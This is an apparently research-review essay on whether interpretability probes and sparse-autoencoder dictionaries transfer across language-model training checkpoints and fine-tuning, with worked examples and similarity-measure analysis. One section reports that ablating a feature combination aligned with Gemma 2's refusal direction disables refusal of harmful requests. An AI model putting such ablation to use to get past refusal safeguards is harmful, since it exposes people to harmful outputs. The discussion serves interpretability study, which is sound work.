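A probe can be trained to detect whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Suppose that plural and singular subjects are equally common, that their average activations lie four standard deviations apart, and that activations are normally distributed around each average with the same spread in every direction. The best probe points along the line between the averages, with its threshold halfway. Each average is then two standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe is right on $\Phi(2)$ = 97.7 percent of sentences, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

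Now let the plural direction turn by an angle $\theta$. The old probe registers only $\cos\theta$ of the separation, while the scatter along it stays the same. If the researcher moves the threshold to the new midpoint, the accuracy is

$$\Phi(2\cos\theta).$$

| Turn | Separation the old probe registers (standard deviations) | Accuracy of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 97.7% |
| 30° | 3.5 | 95.8% |
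| 44° | 2.9 | 92.5% |
| 60° | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| 80° | 0.7 | 63.6% |
| 90° | 0.0 | 50.0% |

A probe refitted after the turn would score 97.7 percent in every row, because the averages are as far apart as before. The old probe fails only because it still measures along the original direction. Its accuracy also falls slowly at first as the angle grows. A turn of 44 degrees, the angle that corresponds to McCann's fitted rotation for Pythia-70M, would lower it by about five points.

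An unmodified probe can do much worse, because its threshold stays where it was. Suppose the class averages lie at 7 and 3 along the probe's direction, with the threshold at 5. If the whole space turns by 60 degrees, the averages along that direction become 3.5 and 1.5. Both are below the threshold, so the probe labels nearly every subject singular, and its accuracy is 53 percent instead of 84. Moving the threshold to 2.5 would recover most of the lost accuracy.

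Interference from other features lowers the probe's accuracy further. Every other feature acts as noise, and in a real network this noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Training gives the probe weights that cancel the strongest interfering features, but after a rotation those weights no longer cancel them properly. If the 60-degree rotation tilts the probe towards a direction in which the scatter is three times as large, the scatter along the probe grows to $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 9} \approx 2.6$ times its original value. Accuracy is then 65 percent, even with a re-centred threshold.

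A dictionary feature can fail more abruptly. Suppose its encoder normally gives a reading of 3 and the feature fires above 2. If the feature's direction rotates by 45 degrees, the reading drops to 2.1 and the feature barely fires. At 60 degrees the reading is 1.5 and the feature stops firing. Other features whose encoder rows lie closer to the new direction may fire instead, making it look as if one concept had vanished and another had appeared.

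After a split, the reader covers only part of the concept. Suppose the concept's inputs split into two groups with perpendicular directions, and the reader lines up with the group that makes up 80 percent of them. It then scores the smaller group the same way as inputs without the concept. With the same noise as before, it detects 97.7 percent of the larger group but only 2.3 percent of the smaller one. Its overall accuracy is 88 percent, the same as after a turn of 54 degrees. A researcher can distinguish the split from the turn only by scoring the groups separately.

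The model's own unembedding matrix can also miss information that is present in the hidden state. In *Learning to Read Out*, a linear probe on the last hidden state of Pythia-6.9B at step 512 could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's unembedding matrix chose the right verb form no better than chance. None of the unembedding matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did better.

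### Tests during pretraining

In the same study, He and colleagues tested how far back a dictionary from the end of training works. They trained SAEs on the rows of Pythia-160M's final unembedding matrix, so these are dictionaries of weights rather than activations. The SAEs failed on the matrices from early checkpoints. SAEs trained separately at each of 32 checkpoints all had an explained variance of at least 0.729, so the early matrices aren't too complicated for an SAE.

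A shared rotation could cause such a failure, but so could features that had not yet formed. Missing features must account for part of it, because no rotation of the final dictionary could recover a distinction that the early matrix lacked. At initialization, a classifier trained on the matrix rows could not separate word categories, such as nouns for animals, from other words. By step 1,000, all 35 categories that He and colleagues tested were decodable.

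Later checkpoints are easier to cover. He and colleagues also fitted one shared dictionary to 32 checkpoints together, then tested it on eight others between steps 10,000 and 123,000, interpolating the encoder and decoder weights for each from the two nearest fitted checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, explained variance was within 0.011 of its level at the fitted checkpoints. The same was true of Pythia-1B at six of the eight checkpoints. The other two lie on either side of step 116,000, where the matrix itself behaves oddly. The feature strengths still came mostly from the fitted checkpoints, so this is mainly a test of directions. It suggests that the directions change smoothly after step 10,000, but it doesn't cover the earlier period, when they change fastest.

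Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes at one pretraining checkpoint and applied them at later ones. The probes estimate how likely the network is to answer a question correctly, given the question and the network's hidden states. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a question the network usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance. One type of probe is a small transformer that takes in hidden states from every layer. When trained at step 200,000 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, it scored 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one, more than a million steps later. A probe of the same type trained at step 1,400,000 scored only slightly higher on the last checkpoint, at 0.778.

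Another type of probe uses LoRA, which adds small trained corrections to the network's own weights. Its score fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same interval. Liu and colleagues explain that the corrections fit the old weights and become obsolete as those weights change. They conclude that the small transformer learns a relation between hidden states and correct answers that is an invariant property of the architecture.

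That conclusion is too strong, because the probe could partly be relying on the question's difficulty, which doesn't depend on the checkpoint. One of the paper's own tests supports this explanation. Adding noise to the weights at step 800,000 lowered the network's average score from 0.50 to 0.29, but the average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe therefore responds to the network's condition much less than it should. The result is also weak evidence about single directions, because the probe is a small transformer and can combine many of them. A linear probe for the same target averaged only 0.58 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so it had almost nothing to transfer.

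No published study appears to have trained an ordinary linear probe for a simple concept at one pretraining checkpoint and applied it unchanged at others. Doing so would test the calculation above directly, and it would take little compute with the public Pythia checkpoints.

### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

Training a finished base model further (fine-tuning), for example to turn it into a chat assistant, worsens a dictionary's fit much less. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time. Switching the text from web pages to chat transcripts raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the increase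 therefore came from the text, so changing both at once would make fine-tuning look more damaging than it is.

In Pythia-70M, by contrast, the explained variance of a dictionary trained on the step-3,000 checkpoint fell below zero by the end of training. The difference likely arises because fine-tuning starts from a finished network and usually changes it far less than most of a pretraining run does.

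Galichin and colleagues argue that the similarity of base and chat activations, the explanation given in earlier work, only partly accounts for the transfer. For 13 to 17 percent of tokens, the cosine between the two models' activations was below 0.9. On these tokens, the squared error of the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. But only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either model were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves the feature space and changes which features fire. They use "feature drift" to mean this change in activity along fixed directions.

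The same measurements would also fit features that have turned. Suppose the dictionary has columns at 0 and 60 degrees, and a feature turns from 0 to 30 degrees. The SAE can reconstruct the new direction perfectly by activating both columns at strength 0.58. Reconstruction stays good and the set of active features changes, even though the feature only turned. A dictionary with tens of thousands of columns offers many such combinations. Comparing the decoder columns of base and chat SAEs, with the difference between SAEs trained from different seeds as a noise floor, would help distinguish the two explanations.

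A feature's direction can also turn while the cosine between whole activations stays above 0.9. Suppose an activation is the sum of a shared mean of length 3 and a perpendicular feature vector of length 1. If the feature vector turns by 60 degrees and stays perpendicular to the mean, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.95.

### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues' most detailed example is refusal in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The chat version refuses harmful instructions, and earlier work had found that a single direction controls this behaviour. Galichin and colleagues estimated the direction as the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then picked the base model's SAE features that fired most selectively on harmful instructions, and looked for the combination of those features' decoder columns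 that best matched the refusal direction.

The combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction when its 64 features were picked from the chat model's activity, and 0.34 when they were picked from the base model's. Only five features appeared in both sets. Removing the chat-model combination from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as low as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the base-model combination lowered it only to about 0.7. Adding the chat-model combination to harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the base-model combination.

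This is good evidence that features in the base dictionary are involved in refusal in the chat model, but weaker evidence that the chat model needed no new directions. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26 percent of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could include directions that the base dictionary lacks. Base models also have no chat template, so the two sets of features come from different token positions, which may explain part of the contrast between them.

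Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction takes away only about a quarter of an activation's component along the refusal direction, yet it disabled refusal as thoroughly as removing the refusal direction itself. Much of the measured difference between harmful and harmless instructions may play no part in refusal, or the effects of removal may add up, since Galichin and colleagues removed the direction at every layer. Either way, the angle between a reader and a concept's direction is a poor guide to the reader's causal effect.

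Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, reported a much more negative result for fine-tuning. They trained a one-layer transformer on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories. They trained a separate SAE on each model and matched features by firing correlation. Only 959 of about 16,000 features in the base model had a match with a correlation above 0.8 in either copy. A feature for variable assignment survived, with an average correlation of 0.85 across the models, but a feature for Python's exception handling was lost, as its closest match in the Lua model had a correlation of 0.41.

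Some features may have disappeared, since a model trained on Lua rarely needs to represent Python's exceptions. But separately trained SAEs learn somewhat different features even on an unchanged network, and a threshold of 0.8 is strict. Both results could hold for the same pair of models, because Horn and Elliott counted the features that two dictionaries shared, whereas Galichin and colleagues tested whether one dictionary could still reconstruct the activations.

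### How far do concept directions move in fine-tuning?

Published measurements of the angle between a single concept's directions before and after fine-tuning are hard to find. Galichin and colleagues compare the features that fire on harmful instructions, but they don't compare the original and fine-tuned models' directions for harmfulness. A rough substitute for the angle is the accuracy a probe loses when it is trained on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one.

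Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, moved linear probes between base models and their fine-tuned versions in six cases, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. The probes detected whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock measured their performance as $d'$, the number of standard deviations between the two classes. On the text's own tokens, the transferred probes lost at most 0.15 on average. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. If a probe starts at a $d'$ of 4, as in the plural example, and the whole loss comes from the feature direction rotating, these losses correspond to angles of about 34 and 58 degrees.

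The angles are only illustrative, because some of the information was also lost. In four of the six cases, probes trained and tested on the same version did worse at the last token on at least one type of text after fine-tuning, by up to 0.9. The small loss on text tokens is also weaker evidence of good transfer than it seems, because many of those probes separated the classes perfectly, and a probe with a wide margin can turn a long way before it makes an error. The chat messages were a better test because they were harder to classify, and the largest loss on them was 0.16. So a probe can transfer well at one position in a prompt and poorly at another, even for the same concept and pair of models.

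*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint, as a version of OLMo 3 goes through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting words and then asks for one name's task, which the probe predicts from the model's activations. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The refitted probe's accuracy fell to 0.792, so refitting removed about half of the drop.

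Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating this half as rotation and the other half as lost information. A refitted probe can recover from any change that new linear weights can handle, including new interference and a shifted threshold. The refitted probe might also have done better with more training data. In another of their measurements on the same model, refitted probes showed no clear trend.

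### A frozen dictionary as a coordinate system

Since base dictionaries carry over so well, researchers can also use them to control fine-tuning. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, did this for continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. They keep the base model's SAE frozen and measure how far each feature's reading departs from a reference value, usually its reading in the base model:

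$$d_i = \text{average over tokens of } \big|f_i^{\text{current}} - f_i^{\text{reference}}\big|$$

The training loss penalizes this change in features that should stay as they are. It also requires a minimum change in the features the current task uses, since otherwise the easiest solution would be to learn nothing.

One variant stores 200 text sequences from each earlier task and protects every feature on them. The other stores no text, only a 197-kilobyte list of the features that each task uses, and during a new task it protects all the features that the new task doesn't need. A standard method that protects individual weights required 6.5 gigabytes per task. In three tests with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the variant without stored text had the best average performance among methods that keep no old data and add no parameters for each task. In one test, its lead over the weight-based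 method was within the variation between seeds.

A large $d_i$ can mean that the model's use of a concept has become stronger or weaker, or that the concept's direction has turned. The difference hardly matters for preventing forgetting, because both changes are unwelcome in a protected feature. The penalty also helps keep the dictionary valid by discouraging turns that would make it obsolete. Ordinary pretraining has no such penalty, and its features have to form and move for the network to learn, so the method's success at preventing forgetting doesn't justify using a frozen dictionary on early pretraining checkpoints.

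### Choosing between reuse and refitting

The options for a new checkpoint differ in cost and in what must be true for them to work:

| Option | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse unchanged | Nothing | Mean, scale and directions are the same |
| Re-centre | A sample of unlabelled activations from both checkpoints | Only the mean and perhaps the scale have changed |
| Rotate | Activations for the same tokens at both checkpoints, and one matrix decomposition | The features have turned together |
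| Continue training | A short SAE training run per checkpoint | Each index keeps its meaning |
| Refit | New labelled activations for a probe, or a full training run and feature matching for an SAE | The labels or the matching rule pick out the same feature |
| Fit jointly | An encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, trained together | One firing pattern describes a feature at all checkpoints |

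For the first three, the reader keeps its weights and the researcher adjusts its input. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the mean activations at the old and new checkpoints, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the typical distances from the mean, and $R$ the rotation that Procrustes alignment fits from old to new. An activation $x$ from the new checkpoint becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + \frac{s_1}{s_2}\,R^{\top}(x - \mu_2).$$

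Leaving out $R$ gives re-centring with a correction for scale. This step needs little data, because a thousand independent tokens determine the mean along a probe's direction to within about 0.03 standard deviations. But the means for both checkpoints must come from the same text. In the plural example, the mean of a balanced sample is at the midpoint between the classes, while the mean of a sample with 80 percent plural subjects is 1.2 standard deviations from that midpoint. A researcher who used the first sample for one checkpoint and the second for the other would misplace the threshold by that amount.

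Rotation can repair a dictionary's reconstruction and still ruin a particular probe, much as alignment ruined the final output matrix in He and colleagues' test of verb agreement. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) found that better alignment between two different models does not mean better probe transfer. The probes that transferred best were simple, had no settings to tune, and matched or beat logistic regression. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those for code and language identification. Retraining the probes on the same features restored their performance, so the features still contained the information. Transfer should be easier between checkpoints of one run than between different models, but these results show why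 a rotation needs testing on the concept of interest.

Continued training suits a long series of closely spaced checkpoints. It saved Xu and colleagues most of the training tokens, but its drawbacks are shifting indices and inertia.

Refitting a probe is the safest choice when labels are available, but the new probe may not measure the same thing as the old one. Laubrock trained probes to separate true from false statements about cities and countries, then tested them on negated statements, such as that a city is not in a certain country. In the base version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter open model, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −1.43. After fine-tuning, a new probe trained on the same statements tended to score the true ones higher, with a $d'$ of 3.05. The first probe seems to have detected whether a city and a country belong together,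 and the second something closer to truth. Comparing only their accuracy on simple statements would not have revealed this difference.

Joint fitting gives every feature one index throughout training, but the number of parameters and the compute required grow with the number of checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues' dictionary with 8,192 features has 403 million parameters across 32 checkpoints, compared with 12.6 million for an SAE of the same width at one checkpoint. Their main dictionary for Pythia-1B has 3.2 billion parameters, about three times as many as the network itself. Fitting it took at most 12 hours on one GPU, because its data are the rows of a weight matrix. Crosscoders trained on activations also require running text through every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues sampled 800 million tokens, which with 32 checkpoints means processing about 26 billion tokens in total.

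The joint dictionary is much sparser than separate SAEs. The one with 8,192 features used about 204 per row, while separate SAEs of the same width used 925 to 1,150 for similar explained variance. However, a sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. And because each feature has a single firing pattern for all checkpoints, the dictionary doesn't show gradual changes in the feature's meaning.

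### A short test before reuse

A researcher with 154 checkpoints doesn't have to refit a dictionary or probe at every one. Testing an existing one at four or five checkpoints shows the range over which it works. The test should begin at the checkpoint where it was fitted, on examples it hasn't seen. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this with probes for true and false statements, checking that they generalize on the original model before applying them without retraining to fine-tuned versions. Without that first check, a researcher could mistake a probe that never worked well for one that fails because the model has changed.

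For a dictionary, the next step is to compare reconstruction at the old and new checkpoints on the same text, before and after re-centring and then after rotation. Training a new SAE at the new checkpoint shows how good reconstruction can be there. If re-centring restores most of the lost reconstruction quality, the directions have probably changed little.

A dictionary can explain most of the variance in a model's weights and still raise the model's loss sharply when its reconstruction replaces them, even at a checkpoint it was trained on. He et al. replaced Pythia-160M's final unembedding matrix with the reconstruction from their narrower dictionary, which explains 78 percent of the variance across checkpoints. The model's loss rose by 3.76 nats, mostly because the reconstructed scores had the wrong scale. In Pythia-1B, a dictionary that explains 86 percent raised the final loss by only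 0.23 nats.

The researcher needs to check firing agreement separately, by running the same tokens through both checkpoints, applying the dictionary to each, and correlating each feature's activations at one checkpoint with its activations at the other. A feature whose activations had all halved would still have a correlation of 1, so the researcher also needs to compare its average activation at the two checkpoints. If a feature no longer fires on some of its earlier inputs, reading those inputs will show whether they form a group of their own, as they would after a split. For a probe, the equivalent check is to compare the frozen probe with a refitted one on the same labelled examples, group by group.

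The last check is a causal test in which the researcher removes or adds the reader's direction at each checkpoint and compares the change in the output with the effect of a random direction of the same size. Accuracy can't replace this check. In one *Refit the Probe* (2026) experiment on a network that tracks matching brackets, the effect of removing the probe's direction fell by more than 98 percent between layers 19 and 23, while the probe's accuracy rose to 99 percent.

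Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar mismatch across checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. At both step 1,000 and step 8,000, a probe predicted the right answer in about 23 percent of the cases that the model got wrong. Pushing the activations along the probe's directions towards the right answer corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. They chose the layer separately at each checkpoint, which may account for part of the difference.

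A direction can also have the opposite of its intended effect. McCann moved three steering vectors, which push a model towards a certain behaviour, between Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. All three had inverted effects until he rotated them. A dictionary or probe that passes the checks on reconstruction and firing but fails the causal one can still detect the concept at the new checkpoint, but it can't be relied on to steer the model or to show which directions the model uses.

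## The claim that representations stabilize early

If representations settled early in training, one dictionary would serve for most of a run. Several studies that compare whole layers across checkpoints seem to show that they do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Early and final representations score as very similar.
2. A high score means that the network has the same features at both times.
3. The same features have the same directions.
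4. Training therefore changes little after the early period.

How much a high score proves depends on which changes the measure can detect.

### What each similarity measure ignores

To compare two checkpoints with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a researcher runs the same tokens through both, subtracts each checkpoint's mean activation, and stores the results as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. CCA finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to either matrix doesn't change the score. The score would be 1 even if one checkpoint's activations were a rotated, stretched or skewed version of the other's.

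CCA gives the same similarity score after any invertible linear map of a representation, which seems reasonable because the next layer's weights could undo the map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that the relative sizes of directions matter. Networks trained from different seeds largely agree on which directions have the most variance, and gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. They also prove that CCA can't distinguish between representations when there are no more tokens than dimensions.

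They recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating $Y$ changes none of these norms, and multiplying $Y$ by a constant changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Stretching one axis does change the score.

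The simplest measure is raw cosine similarity, which compares each token's vector at one checkpoint with its vector at another. It ignores the vectors' lengths, but any change in their direction, including rotation, lowers it.

Take four tokens with activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A quarter turn of the space moves them to (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Then

$$X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 8\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ 8 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{64+4}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{68}} = 1.$$

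The cosine between each token's old and new vectors is 0. CKA between the two checkpoints is still 1, but a probe trained on the first checkpoint would be useless on the second.

CCA can also miss the movement of a single feature. Suppose two independent, equally strong features start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second turns to (0.6, 0.8). An invertible linear map takes the old representation to the new one, so CCA still gives 1, while CKA falls to 0.86.

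| Measure | Whole space rotates | One feature turns towards another | All activations double |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Linear CKA | Same score | Lower | Same score |
| Raw cosine | Lower | Lower | Same score |

### Layers that settle from the bottom up

The claim comes from work on image classifiers. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and compared every layer during training with its final version. Their measure keeps the directions that explain 99 percent of the variance and then applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Except at the very top of the network, layers closer to the input reached their final form sooner.

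They then applied this by freezing the layers one after another during training. In a ten-layer network, layer 3 would stop learning after 30 percent of the run. This saved computation, and the networks seemed to do slightly better on new images.

Freezing is stronger evidence than a similarity score because a frozen layer also keeps its absolute directions. The experiment shows that these classifiers didn't need any later movement in their lower layers. But someone reusing a dictionary needs to know whether those layers stay still without freezing, which the experiment doesn't establish.

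Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found the same order in recurrent language models, an older design that reads text one word at a time. But many of the canonical correlations were still changing after performance had levelled off. They tracked the 100 directions that agreed best between an early checkpoint and the midpoint of training, and the 100 that agreed worst. The best-matched directions stayed stable until the end of training, while the others soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions.

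Morcos and colleagues call the stable directions signal and the unstable ones noise, and conclude that networks learn what is critical for the task by midway through training, much later than the first few percent. The directions agree up to the midpoint because of how the researchers chose them, so only the second half of training can test whether the agreement lasts. They infer from the timing that the unstable directions are noise, without removing them to see whether performance suffers.

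They count it as an advantage of CCA that rotation doesn't affect it. In a toy network that only rotated its internal state at every step, CCA rated all the states as equivalent, while cosine similarity did not. This is an advantage when testing whether two networks hold the same information, but it means CCA can't detect drift that consists of rotation.

### How similar are early and late language models?

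Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, used linear CKA to compare what each attention and feedforward block adds to the residual stream at earlier Pythia checkpoints with what it adds at the last one. The models ranged from 70M to 2.8B parameters. By 20 percent of training, the average CKA score in the largest model was 0.8 for feedforward blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks. In the 70M and 160M models it was only about 0.5, and most of their layers approached their final state near the end of training.

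It is reasonable to assume that early and final representations score as similar in the larger model, but this is doubtful for the small models, which supply much of the direct evidence about features. The standard for early convergence is also lenient. Diehl Martinez and colleagues count a layer as converging early if it reaches a score of 0.45 within the first 10 percent of training.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) supports the later date for small models. It introduces an alternative to SAEs that needs less compute, and uses it to compare checkpoints taken every 10,000 steps with the final checkpoint, for Pythia models from 70M to 410M parameters. The dictionaries for the first two layers matched the final ones only in the last third of training.

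Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) give an earlier date in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba, a language model without attention layers. For each of 10,000 tokens, they found the ten tokens with the most similar activations in each model and measured how many of these neighbours the two models shared. At step 5,000, about 4 percent of the way through training, Pythia already resembled the finished Mamba about as closely as it resembled its own final state. This agreement concerns which tokens lie close together, not absolute directions, because the two models' activation spaces have unrelated coordinates.

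Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a similar stabilization time using CKA, but they first whitened the activations, rescaling them so every direction had equal variance. Whitening stops a few high-variance directions from dominating the score. It also turns every invertible linear map into a rotation, so whitened CKA misses the same changes as CCA. Neighbour overlap is therefore better evidence that the relative geometry has settled. But it is evidence only about local geometry, because the distribution of variance across the whole space didn't stabilize until about 25 percent of the way through training.

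### High scores with different features

Ordinary CKA can stay high while most of what a layer represents is replaced. Suppose the activations have one direction with variance 100 and 500 others with variance 1 each. Between two checkpoints, the strong direction stays the same and the other 500 come to carry entirely unrelated information. Since CKA squares the variances, the score is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 500 \times 1^2} = 0.95.$$

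The layer has replaced 83 percent of its variance and all but one of its 501 directions.

The example is exaggerated, but transformers do tend to have one dominant direction, and the strongest directions can matter little for a task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* by editing the last layer's activations on multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-6.9B scored 0.896 unedited, 0.893 without its ten strongest directions, and 0.202 with only those ten. A measure that mostly reflects the top ten directions would have missed nearly everything the model used for this task.

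*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights resemble each other more than trained models do, so part of the similarity score comes from the shared architecture. The paper compares separate models, but checkpoints from one run also share their starting weights. Studies of convergence should therefore report the similarity between step 0 and the final checkpoint as a baseline.

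*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracks the distances between token embeddings through 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Measures of meaning and grammar stabilized early. The embeddings of frequent words settled first, while those of rarer words still reflected the relationships they had at random initialization. An early embedding of a rare word may therefore resemble the final one because training has hardly changed it.

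### The drift that a score of 0.8 allows

Features can stay the same while their directions change. Rotating all the directions together, by any angle, does not affect CKA, and individual directions can also drift while the score remains fairly high.

To see how much, suppose a layer represents $m$ independent, equally strong features along random directions in $p$ dimensions. Remove any shared rotation, and let each feature then turn at random until its cosine with its old direction is $c$. With many tokens, CKA depends only on the dot products between feature directions. A feature's product with itself is always 1, while the products between different features keep a correlation of $c^2$ with their old values. With $r = m/p$, this gives

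$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1 + r\,c^2}{1 + r}.$$

If there are four times as many features as dimensions, a score of 0.8 corresponds to $c^2 = 0.75$, or an angle of 30 degrees. With equal numbers of features and dimensions, it corresponds to 39 degrees. A score of 0.95 still corresponds to 14 to 18 degrees. New features and changes in strength would also lower the score, so the actual drift may be smaller than these angles. Still, the 0.8 for Pythia-2.8B is compatible with considerable movement of individual features, in addition to any rotation.

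### The case for the first 1 percent

Studies of individual features support early stability better than layer-wide scores do. As described earlier, the firing patterns of long-lived features in two Pythia models are close to final by step 1,000, well before their directions are. Stecher and colleagues also find that far fewer new features appear after this point. By their count, the number of new features per training step falls about 40-fold over the first 1 percent of training and another tenfold over the rest.

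Part of that fall comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. Each checkpoint of Pythia-160M has roughly 3,000 active features, which limits how many births can show up between two checkpoints, however far apart they are. If every feature were replaced between checkpoints, there would be 3,198 births in the first 1,000 steps and 3,115 in the 40,000 steps after step 40,000. The rate per step would fall 41-fold, even though turnover was total in both periods.

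Counting births per pair of checkpoints avoids this problem. Stecher and colleagues again count a feature once for each token on which it fires. By this measure, Pythia-160M has 1.29 million births between steps 0 and 1,000, and 154,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The four later intervals average 23,000, although each is longer than either of the first two. Births therefore become rarer, at least for features that fire often, since a new feature for an uncommon word adds very little to these totals.

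Even with the slowdown, most of the final features appear to form after step 1,000. Of the 3,198 features present at that step, 43 percent of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter. Even if both middle quarters survived at the 43 percent rate, only about 1,040 features would last. The final checkpoint has 2,408 active features, so at least 57 percent of them count as new since step 1,000. Some of these are probably older features that the matching missed, which would make the true figure lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

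The reorganization of the unembedding matrix between steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through Pythia's training) also falls in this period. *Learning to Read Out* dates it with a score that combines six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how far feature directions turn. The score peaks in this window, and 20 of the 21 dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia give the same window. The peak is unlikely to be a coincidence ($p = 0.005$ for the 160M and 1B models and $0.04$ for the 6.9B model).

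In Pythia-160M's matrix, 35 word categories become decodable by step 1,000. They form at about the same time, with 33 making their largest gain in accuracy between steps 128 and 1,000. A category counts as decodable once a classifier's accuracy stays at or above 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its starting level. Guessing gives 0.5, and the median accuracy at the end of training is 0.874, so a category can be decodable by step 1,000 and still improve a lot afterward.

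The score also identifies when change is fastest, and slower change may continue long afterwards. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaks between steps 9,000 and 28,000, 1 to 3 percent of the way through its main training stage. That peak isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.12$), and most features in this model's matrix emerge late. The early window is well established for Pythia but not yet for language models in general.

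### Changes in the other 99 percent

Some well-known kinds of feature form long after this window. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that features for the previous token appear at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In Pythia-160M, features that peaked later tended to respond to more complex patterns, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

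Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of activations in Pythia and OLMo-2 models during training. The rank collapses during the learning-rate warmup, grows two- to threefold, and then shrinks again, while the loss falls almost steadily. In Pythia, accuracy on factual questions improves mainly during this last phase, so late training matters a great deal for at least that ability.

The longest series comes from OLMo-1B. Bayazit and colleagues tested the model's grammar and compared its middle-layer activations across checkpoints. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion training tokens, about 1 percent of the 3 trillion at the last checkpoint they used, but the activations kept changing until the end. BLOOM-1B showed a similar but subtler pattern between 55 and 341 billion tokens.

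This is good evidence against the idea that activations stop moving once a skill has levelled off. But Bayazit and colleagues used raw cosine similarity, which can't distinguish between a shared rotation, a shift in the mean and drift in individual features, any of which could have lowered the cosines. Computing CKA on the same activations would help narrow this down. High CKA with low cosine would suggest rotation, while low CKA would mean that the relative geometry had changed too. The grammar test also covers only a small part of what the model learns, so some of the movement may reflect new abilities.

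The late collapse in Pythia-160M's last measured layer, described earlier, is more dramatic. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in its SAE fell from 612 to 39, with no visible problem in the loss. When activations occupy only a few dimensions, an SAE that keeps 32 features active at a time has little to separate and may use the same small set of features, so the drop doesn't show that the network lost 573 features.

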